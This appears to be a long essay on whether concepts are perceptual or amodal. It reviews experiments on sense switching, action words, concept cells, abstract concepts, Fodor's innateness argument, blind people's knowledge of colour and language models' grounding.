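In *Verifying Different Modality Properties for Concepts Produces Switching Costs*, Pecher, Zeelenberg and Barsalou (2003) looked for the same delay in a task that used only words. They asked 64 volunteers whether a property was usually true of a thing, as in "blender can be loud". Some had just judged another property that people hear, such as the rustling of leaves, and others a property from a different sense, such as the tartness of cranberries. The experimenters hid the 50 pairs of interest among 100 others, so that only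 one judgement in twelve involved the same sense as the one before. Correct answers were slower when the sense had changed, by 29 milliseconds if the noun and the property appeared together and by 20 if the noun appeared about a quarter of a second earlier.

Word association might explain the delay, since "rustling" may make people think of "loud". Pecher and colleagues tested this by giving 88 new volunteers pairs of properties with strong verbal associations, such as "spotless" and "clean". These associations changed the response time by only 1 millisecond, while switching between senses slowed responses by 41. The difference between the two effects narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The delay also disappeared or reversed for some senses in some of the experiments, and the researchers attributed this to noisy data and the small number of properties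 per sense.

Louwerse and Connell (2011) suggested that language could explain part of the effect. Words for sounds tend to occur near other words for sounds, and Louwerse and Connell could sort property words roughly by sense from such statistics alone. In their version of the task, the statistics best explained people's fast responses, while the perceptual categories best explained the slow ones. But word statistics do not explain an earlier result. In *Perceptual processing affects conceptual processing* (2008), van Dantzig, Pecher and colleagues had participants alternate between detecting simple signals and judging properties. Participants judged a property more slowly after a signal in a different sense. The signals came without words, so the delay could not depend on which words occur together.

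In 2007, the philosopher Edouard Machery argued that experiments like these cannot decide the question, because some of the many amodal theories predict the same data. For example, a hypothetical memory could label each amodal entry with a sense, such as "hearing" for "loud" and "taste" for "tart", and take 30 milliseconds to move to an entry with a different label. This memory would produce the delay that Pecher and colleagues found. If detecting a tone also set the current label to "hearing", the memory would produce the later result too.

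Machery also pointed out that hardly anyone denies that people sometimes use mental images, so a result counts against amodal theories only if it comes from a task in which their defenders would not expect images. He added that the perceptual account's success with blenders and cranberries may not extend to every concept. An amodal format looks likely for approximate number, for example. In 2012, Andreas Nieder reported neurons in monkeys that responded to a particular number of items, whether the monkey had seen dots or heard sounds.

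Barsalou had answered the first of these arguments in advance. He wrote that a theory that predicts a result deserves more credit than one that can accommodate any result afterwards. This is a fair point about the switching delay, because Pecher and colleagues predicted it, whereas someone designed the labelled memory to explain it. However, they predicted that people use perceptual systems when they think about properties, and someone who thought that perceptual activity merely accompanies amodal thought could have made the same prediction.

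### Action words and the order of events

Olaf Hauk, Ingrid Johnsrude and Friedemann Pulvermüller reported a similar effect for movement in 2004. They scanned the brains of 14 people as they silently read words such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". The words activated parts of the motor and premotor areas close to, or overlapping with, those active when the same people moved their tongue, fingers or feet. In 2008, Natasha Postle and colleagues used detailed anatomical maps to locate the areas and did not find this ordering by body part.

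Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argued in 2008 that even if the effect is reliable, it does not show that motor activity is part of understanding the word. A reader may first understand "kick" in an amodal code, and activity may then spread to the connected motor areas. Similarly, Pavlov's dogs salivated when they heard a bell, but this does not show that they recognised the bell by salivating. Mahon and Caramazza propose that concepts have an amodal core, and that perceptual and motor information adds detail to it on particular occasions.

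The timing of the effects does not settle whether concepts are stored in perceptual form. In *Modality Switching in a Property Verification Task*, Collins, Pecher and colleagues (2011) recorded the brain's electrical activity during the switching task. Switching from one sense to another altered the N400, a response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and varies with how easily people process its meaning. The senses therefore probably become involved before people have finished understanding the sentence. But activity can spread from one brain area to another within a few tens of milliseconds, so an amodal code could still come first.

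Experimenters can learn more by disturbing the motor system. In 2005, Pulvermüller and colleagues applied weak magnetic pulses to the motor area for the leg while people decided whether strings of letters were words. The pulses sped up responses to leg words, such as "kick", compared with arm words, and pulses to the arm area had the opposite effect. So the motor system can influence how people process such words, though someone can tell that "kick" is a word without thinking much about kicking.

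Zubaida Shebani and Pulvermüller obtained what looked like stronger evidence in 2013. Fifteen people had to remember short lists of action words while tapping out a difficult rhythm. Tapping with the hands impaired memory for words for hand actions, and tapping with the feet impaired memory for words for foot actions. Guillermo Montero-Melis and colleagues repeated the experiment with 77 people and reported in 2022 that they did not find this pattern. Their data were about 91 times more probable if the effect did not exist than if it did.

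Mahon and Caramazza also pointed to patients who, after brain damage, can no longer use a hammer properly but can still name it and say what it is for. Barsalou can reply that the concept of a hammer draws on several senses, so these patients still know how it looks and sounds. This reply is consistent with his theory but makes the theory harder to test, because a person could lose a whole component of a concept with little visible effect.

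### Cells that respond to a person's face and name

In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described recordings from eight patients with severe epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The electrodes, which could record from single neurons, were in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming new memories of events. Of 993 neurons or small clusters of neurons, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of these responded to quite different pictures of the same person or thing. One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some of her in a masked costume, to a drawing of her and to her written name. In 2009, the team found cells that also responded to the spoken name. Researchers call cells like these concept cells.

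Despite the name, concepts and cells are very unlikely to match one to one. In 2006, Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated from such recordings that roughly one neuron in 200 in this region responds to any given item. If someone can recognise 10,000 people and things, an average neuron should respond to about 50 of them. Experimenters can show only a small sample of pictures, so they will usually miss the other items that a neuron responds to.

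A cell that responds in much the same way to a face, a row of letters and a sound does not seem to use the code of any one sense, so it looks like evidence for amodal concepts. A 2025 study by Hernan Rey, Quian Quiroga and colleagues strengthened this impression. Patients learned two stories about the same person or place. About 97% of the cells that responded to the person or place did so in the same way in both stories during learning, and all of them did during recall. This is roughly what one would expect of a symbol that contributes the same thing to every thought it occurs in.

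But such cells also fit Barsalou's theory. They could belong to the association areas that reactivate perceptual records, so activity in the Halle Berry cell would help re-create her face and voice. Varun Wadia and colleagues showed in 2024 that such re-creation occurs. They recorded from neurons in a visual area that respond to particular features of objects. When patients imagined objects, about 40% of these neurons responded much as they had when the patients saw the same objects. Defenders of amodal concepts can accept this result, though, because the patients had been asked to imagine the objects.

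It is also unclear whether the concept depends on these cells. They typically respond about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, by which time the patient may already have recognised it. Adults who suffer damage to the hippocampus have great difficulty forming new memories but keep most of the concepts they had. Quian Quiroga thinks the cells help to build memories of events out of the people and places involved. Mahon and Caramazza's argument about motor activity therefore applies here too, since the activity of concept cells may be a result of understanding.

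### Which evidence separates the two views

On the modal view, thinking of a bicycle consists largely in re-creating perceptual and motor states. On Mahon and Caramazza's view, the essential part is an amodal state, and the re-creation is an addition. The switching delay, the activity for action words and the concept cells are compatible with both views. Weiskopf raises a similar objection about brain scans in *Concept empiricism and the vehicles of thought*. Conceptual tasks activate both perceptual and non-perceptual systems, so activity in the perceptual systems does not show that they, rather than the non-perceptual ones, play the role of concepts.

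The views differ more clearly on how brain damage should affect knowledge. In 1999, Barsalou cited patients who had lost knowledge of animals after damage to visual areas and others who had lost knowledge of tools after damage to motor areas. This makes sense if people know animals mainly by sight and tools mainly by use. But in 1998, Caramazza and Jennifer Shelton had described a patient, E.W., who had lost much of her knowledge of animals and was about as poor at judging what they do as what they look like. If she had lost only visual records, her other knowledge of animals should have been better preserved. Caramazza and Shelton concluded that the brain has separate systems for categories such as animals.

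Semantic dementia supports the same conclusion. In this disease, the front of the temporal lobes wastes away, and patients gradually lose their knowledge of things, whichever sense is tested. A patient may fail to recognise a dog from its picture, its name or its bark although her sight and hearing are still fairly good. Working perceptual areas are therefore not enough for having the concept, which is a serious problem for anyone who locates concepts in those areas alone. Barsalou can attribute the loss to damage to the association areas that coordinate simulations in his theory, and the disease does not show that these areas could support the concept without the senses.

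In 2022, Leonardo Fernandino and colleagues compared patterns of brain activity for many words. In most of the association areas they examined, words had similar patterns when the things they stand for are similar in how they look, feel or move, or in other aspects of experience. Taxonomic categories and word statistics explained little more of the similarity. If the code were purely arbitrary, there would be no reason to expect this, because the code for "bicycle" could resemble the code for "justice" as easily as the code for "scooter". But a summary can preserve the similarities between experiences without using the code of sight, touch or any other sense, just as a table of distances between towns preserves their layout without being a map.

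Barsalou's 2026 entry on grounded cognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists this as an open question. He now writes that states across the sensory and motor systems constitute representations "at least significantly", and he gives language an important role. He also describes a compromise, which he credits to Mahon, in which amodal symbols are central and simulations peripheral. He still sees little or no convincing evidence for amodal symbols in the brain, and asks how they could have arisen in humans if other animals lack them. Amodal theorists can answer that other animals may have them too, as Nieder's work with monkeys suggests for number. If the association areas hold summaries of experience that preserve its similarities but belong to no single sense, both sides are partly right, and Barsalou went too far when he originally denied that such areas replace the perceptual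 records.

### Justice, truth and other abstract concepts

Nobody can see or touch justice, so a perceptual theory must explain what a person re-creates when thinking about it. Some linguists have proposed that people understand abstract things through metaphors, so they might think of justice as a pair of balanced scales, or of anger as hot liquid bursting from a container. Barsalou considers this inadequate as a complete account. Someone who knew only that anger is like an exploding liquid would hardly understand anger, and wouldn't know which features of the liquid apply to anger.

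He proposes instead that people attend to their own feelings and mental operations just as they attend to a bicycle's wheel. The concept of anger would then include records of seeing one's goal blocked, a strong feeling, and acts such as taking revenge. His account of truth also relies on a mental operation. Suppose someone hears that there is a bicycle in the hall, simulates it, goes to look and finds that the simulation matches what she sees. If she leaves out the bicycle and the hall but keeps the pattern of simulating, comparing and matching, she has the beginnings of a concept of truth. A failed match can serve for falsity and negation, which answers part of Geach's question about where "not" comes from.

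But the match also occurs when she is wrong, for example when the bicycle she sees in the hall is really a life-sized photograph. The records therefore capture only what it is for something to seem true. The same method has a worse problem with justice. A person might remember a court punishing a thief, children sharing a cake, and her own resentment at getting the smallest slice. In each case she compared what someone got with what they ought to have got. The idea of what someone ought to get is most of the concept of justice, and none of these records explains where it came from.

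In his 2026 entry, Barsalou replies that amodal theories have had surprisingly little success with abstract concepts either. This is largely right, because a theorist who says that the mind contains a symbol for justice has only named what she needs to explain. Some evidence also supports his own view. In 2013, Christine Wilson-Mendenhall and colleagues scanned people who were thinking about words such as "convince" and "arithmetic" in suitable situations. "Convince" activated areas involved in understanding other people, and "arithmetic" activated areas involved in dealing with number. So people seem to draw on more than words when they think about abstract matters.

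However, brain areas for number and for understanding other people are not perceptual in the ordinary sense. Barsalou says he uses "perceptual" for any aspect of experience, including introspection. This broader use helps him account for abstract concepts, but it weakens the original claim, since an amodal theorist could agree that the concept of comparison has something to do with the experience of comparing. In 2009, the philosopher Guy Dove drew the more modest conclusion that the mind uses several formats, with perceptual ones more important for concepts such as "bicycle" than for those such as "justice". In *Moving beyond the distinction between concrete and abstract concepts* (2018), Barsalou, Dutriaux and Scheepers propose giving up this division, arguing that the main purpose of both kinds of concept is to help people organise the elements of a situation so that they can act in it.

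### Whether perceptual concepts can combine

People can think about things they have never encountered, such as a bicycle on top of a cloud. Anyone who can think that Mary ate the fish can normally also think that the fish ate Mary. Amodal theorists explain both abilities with symbols that recombine like words. They have often doubted that images could do the same, since a photograph of snow and a photograph of a ball do not combine into the idea of a snowball.

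Barsalou answers that simulators, unlike photographs, have parts that can be filled in different ways. The simulator for "above" consists of two regions, one over the other. A person learns it by attending to the positions of things and ignoring the things themselves. She can then put a simulated bicycle in the upper region and a cloud in the lower one, or swap them. She can also fill the lower region with a second arrangement, such as a jet to the left of a cloud, and keep nesting arrangements this way indefinitely. The content of the simulations makes some combinations harder than others. People find it hard to imagine a watermelon running because it has no legs, but easy to imagine a chair running. A system of arbitrary symbols would combine "running" with either word equally well.

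Explaining how people combine concepts is harder for Prinz, because he can appeal only to the stand-ins. In his account, a person who hears a phrase such as "purple apple" first searches her memory for a suitable stand-in. If she finds none, she combines the defaults for the separate words, for instance by replacing red with purple in her default apple. Finally, she uses her other knowledge to fill gaps and remove contradictions.

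Rice tests this with "pet fish". The typical pet is furry and has four legs, and the typical fish is found in the sea or on a plate, so the two defaults combine badly. People who have seen goldfish can add that a pet fish lives in a bowl. But the combined concept then depends on what each person knows, so two people who share the concepts "pet" and "fish" may form different concepts of a pet fish. The combined concept has also lost "furry", so a person cannot recover her concept of a pet from it. Rice thinks this leaves Prinz unable to explain why people who can think one thought can generally also think thoughts that rearrange its parts.

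The pet fish example is less of a problem for perceptual format as such, because a list of typical features in an amodal code, with "furry" and "four-legged" under "pet", would fail in the same way. A symbol that stands for all pets and contributes the same thing to every combination would avoid the difficulty, but it would not by itself explain why people expect pet fish to live in bowls. Barsalou is better placed than Prinz here, because he identifies the concept of a pet with the whole simulator, which still contains information about fur and dogs when a person is thinking about a goldfish. He would still have to explain how the person selects the parts of "pet" that suit a fish, and he leaves open what controls the combination of concepts.

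## Whether concepts must come from perception

How concepts are stored does not settle whether they come from perception. Rationalists, or nativists, hold that many concepts depend little on the thinker's perceptions, because she is born with them or with special mechanisms for forming them. They look for evidence in newborns, who have perceived very little. Another test is to study people born blind, who talk and reason about colours they have never seen, or computer models trained only on text.

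### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a simple concept

Fodor's case for innate concepts began with how people learn. He argued in 1975 that psychologists had only one account of concept learning, in which the learner forms a hypothesis about what a word covers and tests it. In an invented experiment, someone sees coloured shapes one at a time and hears which of them are "fleps". After a few examples she guesses that a thing is a flep if it is green or square, and the next examples fit her guess. But she could not have formed this hypothesis unless she could already think "green or square", so the examples only taught her which concept goes with the word.

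She may have put the concept together on the spot from "green", "or" and "square", but a concept that has no parts cannot be built this way. If "dog" has no definition in other terms, the correct hypothesis about the word "dog" is that it applies to dogs, and a child who can think that already has the concept. Since so few everyday words have a definition that works, Fodor concluded that nearly every concept a single word expresses is innate, and that experience merely triggers it, much as the sight of a moving object makes a newly hatched duckling follow it. In 2008 he argued that people cannot learn complex concepts either, because a learner who tests a hypothesis about fleps must already be using the complex concept.

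The child who weighed "dog" against "Dalmatian" fits Fodor's description well, since she had both hypotheses from the start. But his conclusion that such concepts are innate is hard to believe for "carburettor", which humans would have had as an unused concept since the Stone Age. Most critics answer that people can learn concepts in ways other than testing hypotheses.

A simple device shows one of them. It keeps a number for "green" and a number for "square", both starting at 0. It adds up the numbers for the features a thing has and answers "flep" if the total is above 0.5. Whenever it misses a flep, it adds 1 to the number for each feature that flep has.

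| Thing | Total | Answer | Correct answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green circle | 0 | no | yes | "green" becomes 1 |
| red square | 0 | no | yes | "square" becomes 1 |
| red circle | 0 | no | no | none |
| green square | 2 | yes | yes | none |

The device now sorts all such shapes correctly. It could register green and square from the start, but nothing in it stood for "green or square" until the examples changed its numbers, and it never formed a hypothesis. A follower of Fodor can object that sorting shapes is not yet thinking about fleps, and that such a change is no more learning than acquiring a concept through a blow to the head. The comparison with the blow seems unfair, because the device's numbers depend on which things are fleps, whereas the blow would have the same effect whatever fleps were. If only hypothesis testing counts as learning, people may never learn a simple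 concept, but they could still get it from experience.

In 1998 the philosopher Eric Margolis described how a person might get from sorting things to thinking about them. A child sees a dog, stores its appearance and creates a new mental symbol for animals of the same kind. She assumes that these animals share some hidden nature that makes them look and behave as they do. From then on, dogs activate the symbol because they match the stored appearance. Fodor held, roughly, that a simple symbol stands for whatever reliably activates it in the right way, so by his theory the symbol can refer to dogs. The child can acquire the concept of dogs this way without already having it, but she must already assume that animals come in kinds with hidden natures. Rationalists and empiricists disagree about where such assumptions come from.

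### What newborns bring with them

Laurence and Margolis (2024), in *The Building Blocks of Thought*, reject Fodor's claim that nobody can learn a new concept and defend a more moderate rationalism. In their view, many concepts on many subjects are either innate or acquired through "rationalist learning mechanisms", inborn systems that each specialise in one subject, such as faces or animals. Their seven arguments are meant to form an inference to the best explanation of all the evidence.

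One of the seven arguments is based on early development. In 2009 Véronique Izard and colleagues played sequences of syllables to babies who were at most a few days old. Babies who heard sequences of four syllables then looked longer at pictures of four shapes than at pictures of twelve, and babies who heard sequences of twelve did the reverse. The babies were worse at matching sounds to shapes when one number was only twice the other. Nobody could have taught them that the number of things they hear can match the number they see.

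Another argument relies on evidence from animals, because experimenters can control everything an animal sees from the moment it hatches. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara raised chicks alone, each with one small object that became its companion. In a test they published in 2011, the object disappeared and the chick had to choose between two screens, only one of which was tall, wide or raised enough to conceal it. The chicks went to that screen even if the experimenters had never let them touch or peck the object, so they had not learned from handling it that it was solid.

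The argument from neural wiring draws on cases where the brain failed to learn something that general-purpose learning should have let it learn. In 2003 Martha Farah and Carol Rabinowitz described a boy whose brain was damaged when he was one day old. At 16 he knew far less about living things than about man-made ones, even when the facts had nothing to do with appearance. If the brain acquired all its knowledge by general-purpose learning, the healthy parts should have learned about living things in those 16 years. Studies of blind people also support this argument. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports distinct patterns for living things in the brains of people born blind, so this specialisation cannot depend on having seen animals.

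An empiricist can treat the babies' response to number as a perceptual ability that supplies material for a concept of number but is not yet a concept. This is less convincing for number than for brightness, because number is not specific to one sense. Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood trained general-purpose neural networks on simulated views from a chick's enclosure and reported in 2023 that the networks learned to recognise an object from new angles, as chicks do. This weakens the case that chicks need special equipment to recognise objects, though it does not explain their choice between screens. The boy is a single patient, and his damage affected visual areas, which may matter more for learning about animals than about tools.

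Empiricists and rationalists agree that people learn most of what they know, and that something must be unlearned, since every learner needs an inductive bias. Empiricists think the unlearned part is small and general, such as attention, memory and a tendency to group similar things. Rationalists think it includes many pieces that serve particular subjects, though they disagree about how many. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposes six inborn systems of "core knowledge", for subjects such as objects, number and other people. In *Concepts, core knowledge, and the rationalism–empiricism debate*, Margolis and Laurence (2024) argue that this is too restrictive, because the evidence available to children is often too poor to explain the concepts they form.

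Some forms of empiricism allow for innate concepts. Greenberg notes that Prinz and Barsalou, unlike Locke, do not base their empiricism on doubts about innate concepts. On his reading, they claim that a concept's content comes from the contents of perception. An inborn template for faces could satisfy this claim, since its content concerns how faces look. Innate concepts are a much greater problem for the claim that each thinker must get every concept from her own experience.

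### What people born blind know about animals

Locke told of a studious blind man who announced that he now understood scarlet to be like the sound of a trumpet. Hume also held that someone born blind can have no idea of colour. If they were right, blind people who describe how things look should only be repeating what they have heard, or should go wrong as soon as someone asks for more detail.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested 20 adults who had been blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For every pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put both in the same pile, and correlated the two groups' counts. A correlation of 1 would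 mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. The researchers also scored how briefly and uniformly the sighted participants described their piles, with a higher score meaning that the piles were easier to put into words.

| Sorted by | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, which is the easiest to describe. If they mainly remembered descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on it. Sighted people made clear piles of white, pink, black and grey animals, but the blind group's results contained no such piles.

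Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. When participants had to choose the odd shape out of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, 65% of the sighted chose the parrot, but 63% of the blind chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Nine in ten blind participants knew that pigeons have feathers, but 30% thought that elephants have fur and half thought that hippos do, as one would expect if they were reasoning from what is true of most land mammals. Sharks have scales that are too fine to see easily. Most blind participants (55%) said that sharks have scales, a sensible inference about a fish, whereas most sighted participants said that they have skin.

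Blind and sighted participants also differed on size, which people can in principle learn by touch. On average, the two groups put animals in nearly the same order, and 15 of the 20 blind participants judged elephants bigger than rhinos, compared with 19 of the 20 sighted. But only the sighted consistently judged bears bigger than cows. The blind participants knew the broad groups of animals well but knew less about the individual animals within them.

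One weakness in the argument against learning from descriptions is that sighted people may seldom mention an animal's colour in ordinary talk, even though they can easily describe it when an experimenter asks. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful*, analysed film and television subtitles and argued that such language is a poor guide to the typical colours of animals. If so, blind people may disagree about colour because they seldom hear it described, and may still learn other things from descriptions. Kim and colleagues also could not rule out an explanation that goes back to Locke, that a blind person who hears that something is round can draw on round things she has touched but has no comparable experience for "white".

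### How colour works

Someone can understand colour without knowing which animals are white. Kim, Bedny and two colleagues investigated this in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), with 20 blind and 19 sighted participants. They asked what colour a thing usually is, why it has that colour, and how likely two things of that kind are to have the same colour. The groups often disagreed about the usual colour but gave very similar answers to the other two questions. One blind participant thought polar bears were black, and explained that this would help them absorb heat and stay warm, according to Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022). Both groups thought two strawberries were more likely to be the same colour than two cars. They also made similar judgements about imaginary objects on a remote island, which they could not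 have memorised facts about.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various man-made things are likely to have. The 60 things came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book, which benefits from many colours because they attract children, and an instruction manual, which does not. Blind participants' answers correlated on average 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted participants. Both groups' average answers correlated strongly with separate ratings of how useful many colours would be to each thing (0.82 for the blind group and 0.84 for the sighted group). Asked about the fairy-tale book, one blind participant said that colours grab a child's attention, while a sighted participant mentioned the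 colourful books at home.

When Hauptman and colleagues looked only at the difference within each pair, the two sighted samples agreed much more with each other (0.86) than with the blind participants (0.51). Sighted people probably remember details that one cannot infer from a thing's purpose. A similar gap appears in associations between the senses. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people who had been blind since early life judge red to be heavier than yellow, but to a lesser extent than sighted people do. People may learn much of this association from language, and seeing colours appears to strengthen it.

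Blind people can explain, compare and predict colours, so the trumpet story is a poor picture of what they understand. On most accounts of what a concept is, these abilities are enough for having colour concepts. Blind people cannot recognise red by sight or imagine how it looks, and someone who counts this as part of the concept of red will say that they have only a partial concept.

### Two codes for colour in the brain

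Blind and sighted people could give the same answers by using different inner states. Xiaoying Wang, Yanchao Bi and colleagues compared the two groups' brains in *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020). If a region encodes the colours of objects, things with similar colours, such as strawberries and tomatoes, should produce similar patterns of activity there. A region in the visual cortex showed this similarity in sighted people but not in blind people. *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind* (Lu, Wang and Bi, 2023) identifies this region as the posterior fusiform gyrus. A region in the upper part of the left anterior temporal lobe, near the front of the brain's side, carried colour knowledge in both groups.

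A sighted person therefore seems to store the redness of strawberries in two forms, only one of which requires having seen red. The region common to both groups lies in the part of the brain that wastes away in semantic dementia, so it is a good candidate for where the kind of code that amodal theorists propose is stored. An earlier study, *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind* (2018), found that a nearby area also supports concepts of things that blind people cannot perceive by any sense, such as "freedom" and "rainbow".

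Defenders of perceptual concepts could answer that blind people may map visual properties onto other senses, a possibility that *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* raises. That could work for shape, and perhaps for associations such as the one between red and weight. It is harder to see what touch or hearing would contribute to the knowledge that strawberries and tomatoes are alike in colour.

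The two codes may also depend on each other. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* examined 33 stroke patients and 35 healthy people. Patients with stronger connections between language areas and the visual cortex had clearer patterns for object colours in the visual cortex and did better on questions about those colours. According to the study's full title, such knowledge "requires" this connection. However, *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) reports that macaques, which have no developed language, also represent the typical colours of objects. Language may therefore shape the visual code in humans without being necessary for having one.

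### What language models learn from text

People born blind can still touch, hear, smell and feel pain. A language model trained only on text has no senses, so it is a better test of how much language alone can convey. Hauptman and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 their questions about fairy-tale books and manuals, and its answers correlated about 0.5 with those of individual blind and sighted people. On the differences within pairs, its answers agreed with the blind group's (0.60) but not significantly with the sighted group's (0.23).

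Hauptman and colleagues describe this GPT-4 as trained exclusively on text. The version they used accepted only text, but OpenAI had presented GPT-4 in 2023 as a model that also handles images, so its training may well have included pictures. Qihui Xu and colleagues counted GPT-4 among the models with visual training in a 2025 study that compared several models' ratings of about 4,400 words with human ratings. The models agreed well with people on qualities such as how pleasant or familiar a thing is, less well on the senses, and least well on movement, such as how much a word involves the hands or feet. Models with visual training came closer to people on dimensions related to sight.

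Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, used a freer task with abstract words, such as "justice". They asked 21 models to list four properties or situations that each of 293 words brings to mind, as people had done in an earlier experiment. They sorted the answers into four categories: perception and movement, feelings and inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. For each category, they correlated how often a model gave such answers for each word with how often people did. The best model reached an average correlation of about 0.37, while two panels of people would reach about 0.97. A second experiment with different words and categories had a similar result. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did.

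The models did far better when the researchers named the dimensions and asked for ratings, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion or colour. The best correlation was 0.76. *The Grounding Gap* gives the human ceiling for this task as about 0.89 in the main text and 0.78 in an appendix, so the best model was either somewhat below people or almost level with them. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover these dimensions when asked about them but, when answering freely, do not draw on them as people do.

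Six of the 21 models accept only text, two each from the Llama 3.1, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families. The others, including all the Claude, Gemini and Gemma models, also accept images, so the study as a whole does not test learning from text alone. In the free listing, though, text-only models have the two highest scores, and the six average about 0.31, compared with 0.27 for the other fifteen. Image input evidently does not close the gap for abstract words.

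Large models that accept images scored highest (up to 0.89) on ratings of colour, taste, touch and the other senses, which fits what Xu and colleagues found. But Qwen3 8B, which takes only text, scored 0.81, while a related model of the same size that accepts images scored 0.30. Across these models, size and training methods vary along with image input, so we can't attribute the high scores to images alone. Many of the best models still scored poorly on movement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 0.88 on the senses and 0.12 on movement.

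The gap in free listing is probably smaller than the figures of 0.37 and 0.97 suggest. The human figure, 0.97, compares one panel's average with another's, and averaging cancels out individual quirks. A single person would agree less closely with the average, and ten runs of one model may resemble one person more than a panel. But the models' answers were much more like one another's than like people's, so the models share a way of answering that differs from the human one.

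Such a difference does not show that the models lack the concepts. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind participants listed fewer perceptual features of animals than sighted participants did, but few people would conclude that the blind participants have no concept of a cat. A list reveals what comes to mind first, and it is not surprising that a system trained to predict words lists different ones.

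### Whether pictures and text lead to the same structure

If text carries much of what people learn by seeing, a model trained on text and a model trained on pictures should, to some extent, represent the same things as similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such models do, and increasingly so as they get larger. The researchers proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal reality.

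The two models' activations cannot be compared directly, because they may have different numbers of units and no units in common. Researchers therefore compare similarities. They run a set of pictures through the vision model and the pictures' captions through the language model, so that every item has a vector in each. For each model, they then compute the similarity of every pair of items, usually by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results:

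K(i, j) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

The table of all these values is a kernel, and two models are aligned if their kernels are similar. Huh and colleagues measured alignment mainly by finding each item's *k* nearest neighbours in both kernels and counting how many they share. An invented example with five items and *k* = 2 shows the procedure.

| Item | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Shared |
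|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog, goldfish | dog, goldfish | 2 of 2 |
| dog | cat, goldfish | cat, goldfish | 2 of 2 |
| goldfish | orange, lemon | cat, dog | 0 of 2 |
| orange | lemon, goldfish | lemon, cat | 1 of 2 |
| lemon | orange, goldfish | orange, dog | 1 of 2 |

The models share 6 of 10 neighbours, so the alignment is 0.6. This is only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance, because each item has only four possible neighbours and two models with randomly chosen neighbours would share half of them on average. In the actual test, with ten neighbours per picture and about a thousand pictures, chance was about 0.01. The best pairs of models reached about 0.16, which is far above chance but far from complete agreement.

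Huh and colleagues explained the agreement by how often things occur together. If cats appear in 10% of scenes, sofas in 10% and both in 4%, they occur together four times as often as they would if they were independent. The logarithm of this ratio is their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / [P(a) × P(b)] )

Here the value is log 4, or about 1.4. Under certain assumptions, training gives a network vectors whose products reproduce these values. If pictures and sentences record the same events, the values should be the same for both, and so should the kernels. But people do not write down everything they see. They mention black sheep more readily than white ones because everyone expects sheep to be white. Blind people may face the same obstacle with the colours of animals.

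In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues argued that a model's size alone can raise alignment scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models of 10 layers allow 100 comparisons, and two models of 40 layers allow 1,600, so the best match tends to be higher for the larger models even if every match is accidental. Having more units in a network also makes accidental similarity more likely. To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled the items, so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and measured how far the real score exceeded the scores from shuffled data.

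After this correction, much of the apparent convergence in the overall pattern of similarities disappeared. Models trained on pictures and models trained on text still overlapped significantly in which items they placed close together. Gröger and colleagues call their weaker hypothesis Aristotelian. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly notes that better performance goes with closer alignment only when alignment is measured by neighbour overlap.

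*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also raises a conceptual objection to the grander claim about reality. It accepts that models trained on different kinds of data come to share a structure, but points out that a representation cannot converge on the probabilities of events in the world, because those probabilities are not themselves a representation. Agreement between models also does not show what their states are about, as Landau and Keren argue. The surviving result is still relevant to the origin of concepts, because it suggests that text preserves some of the similarities between things that people see. It does not show that the language model would have found these similarities without sighted people, because they wrote the captions in the test and much of the model's training text.

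### Other people's perceptions

What blind people understand about colour is strong evidence against the view that each thinker must get a concept from her own perception through the matching sense. An empiricist can still hold the weaker view that somebody must have perceived the thing. Most of what a blind person hears about yellow comes from people who have seen bananas and school buses, and such people also wrote most of what a language model reads. On this view, language passes on the results of perception, so a concept can derive from other people's perceptions.

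This weaker view is much harder to refute, since every human community includes people who can see. Ultraviolet light is a better test, because people in general cannot see it. In 1801 Johann Ritter noticed that silver chloride darkened fastest just beyond the violet end of the spectrum, where he could see no light, and inferred that invisible radiation caused the darkening. Blind people's knowledge of colour also comes partly from inference. They have heard that children's books are colourful and that birds have feathers, and they work out the rest from what things are for and what kind they belong to.

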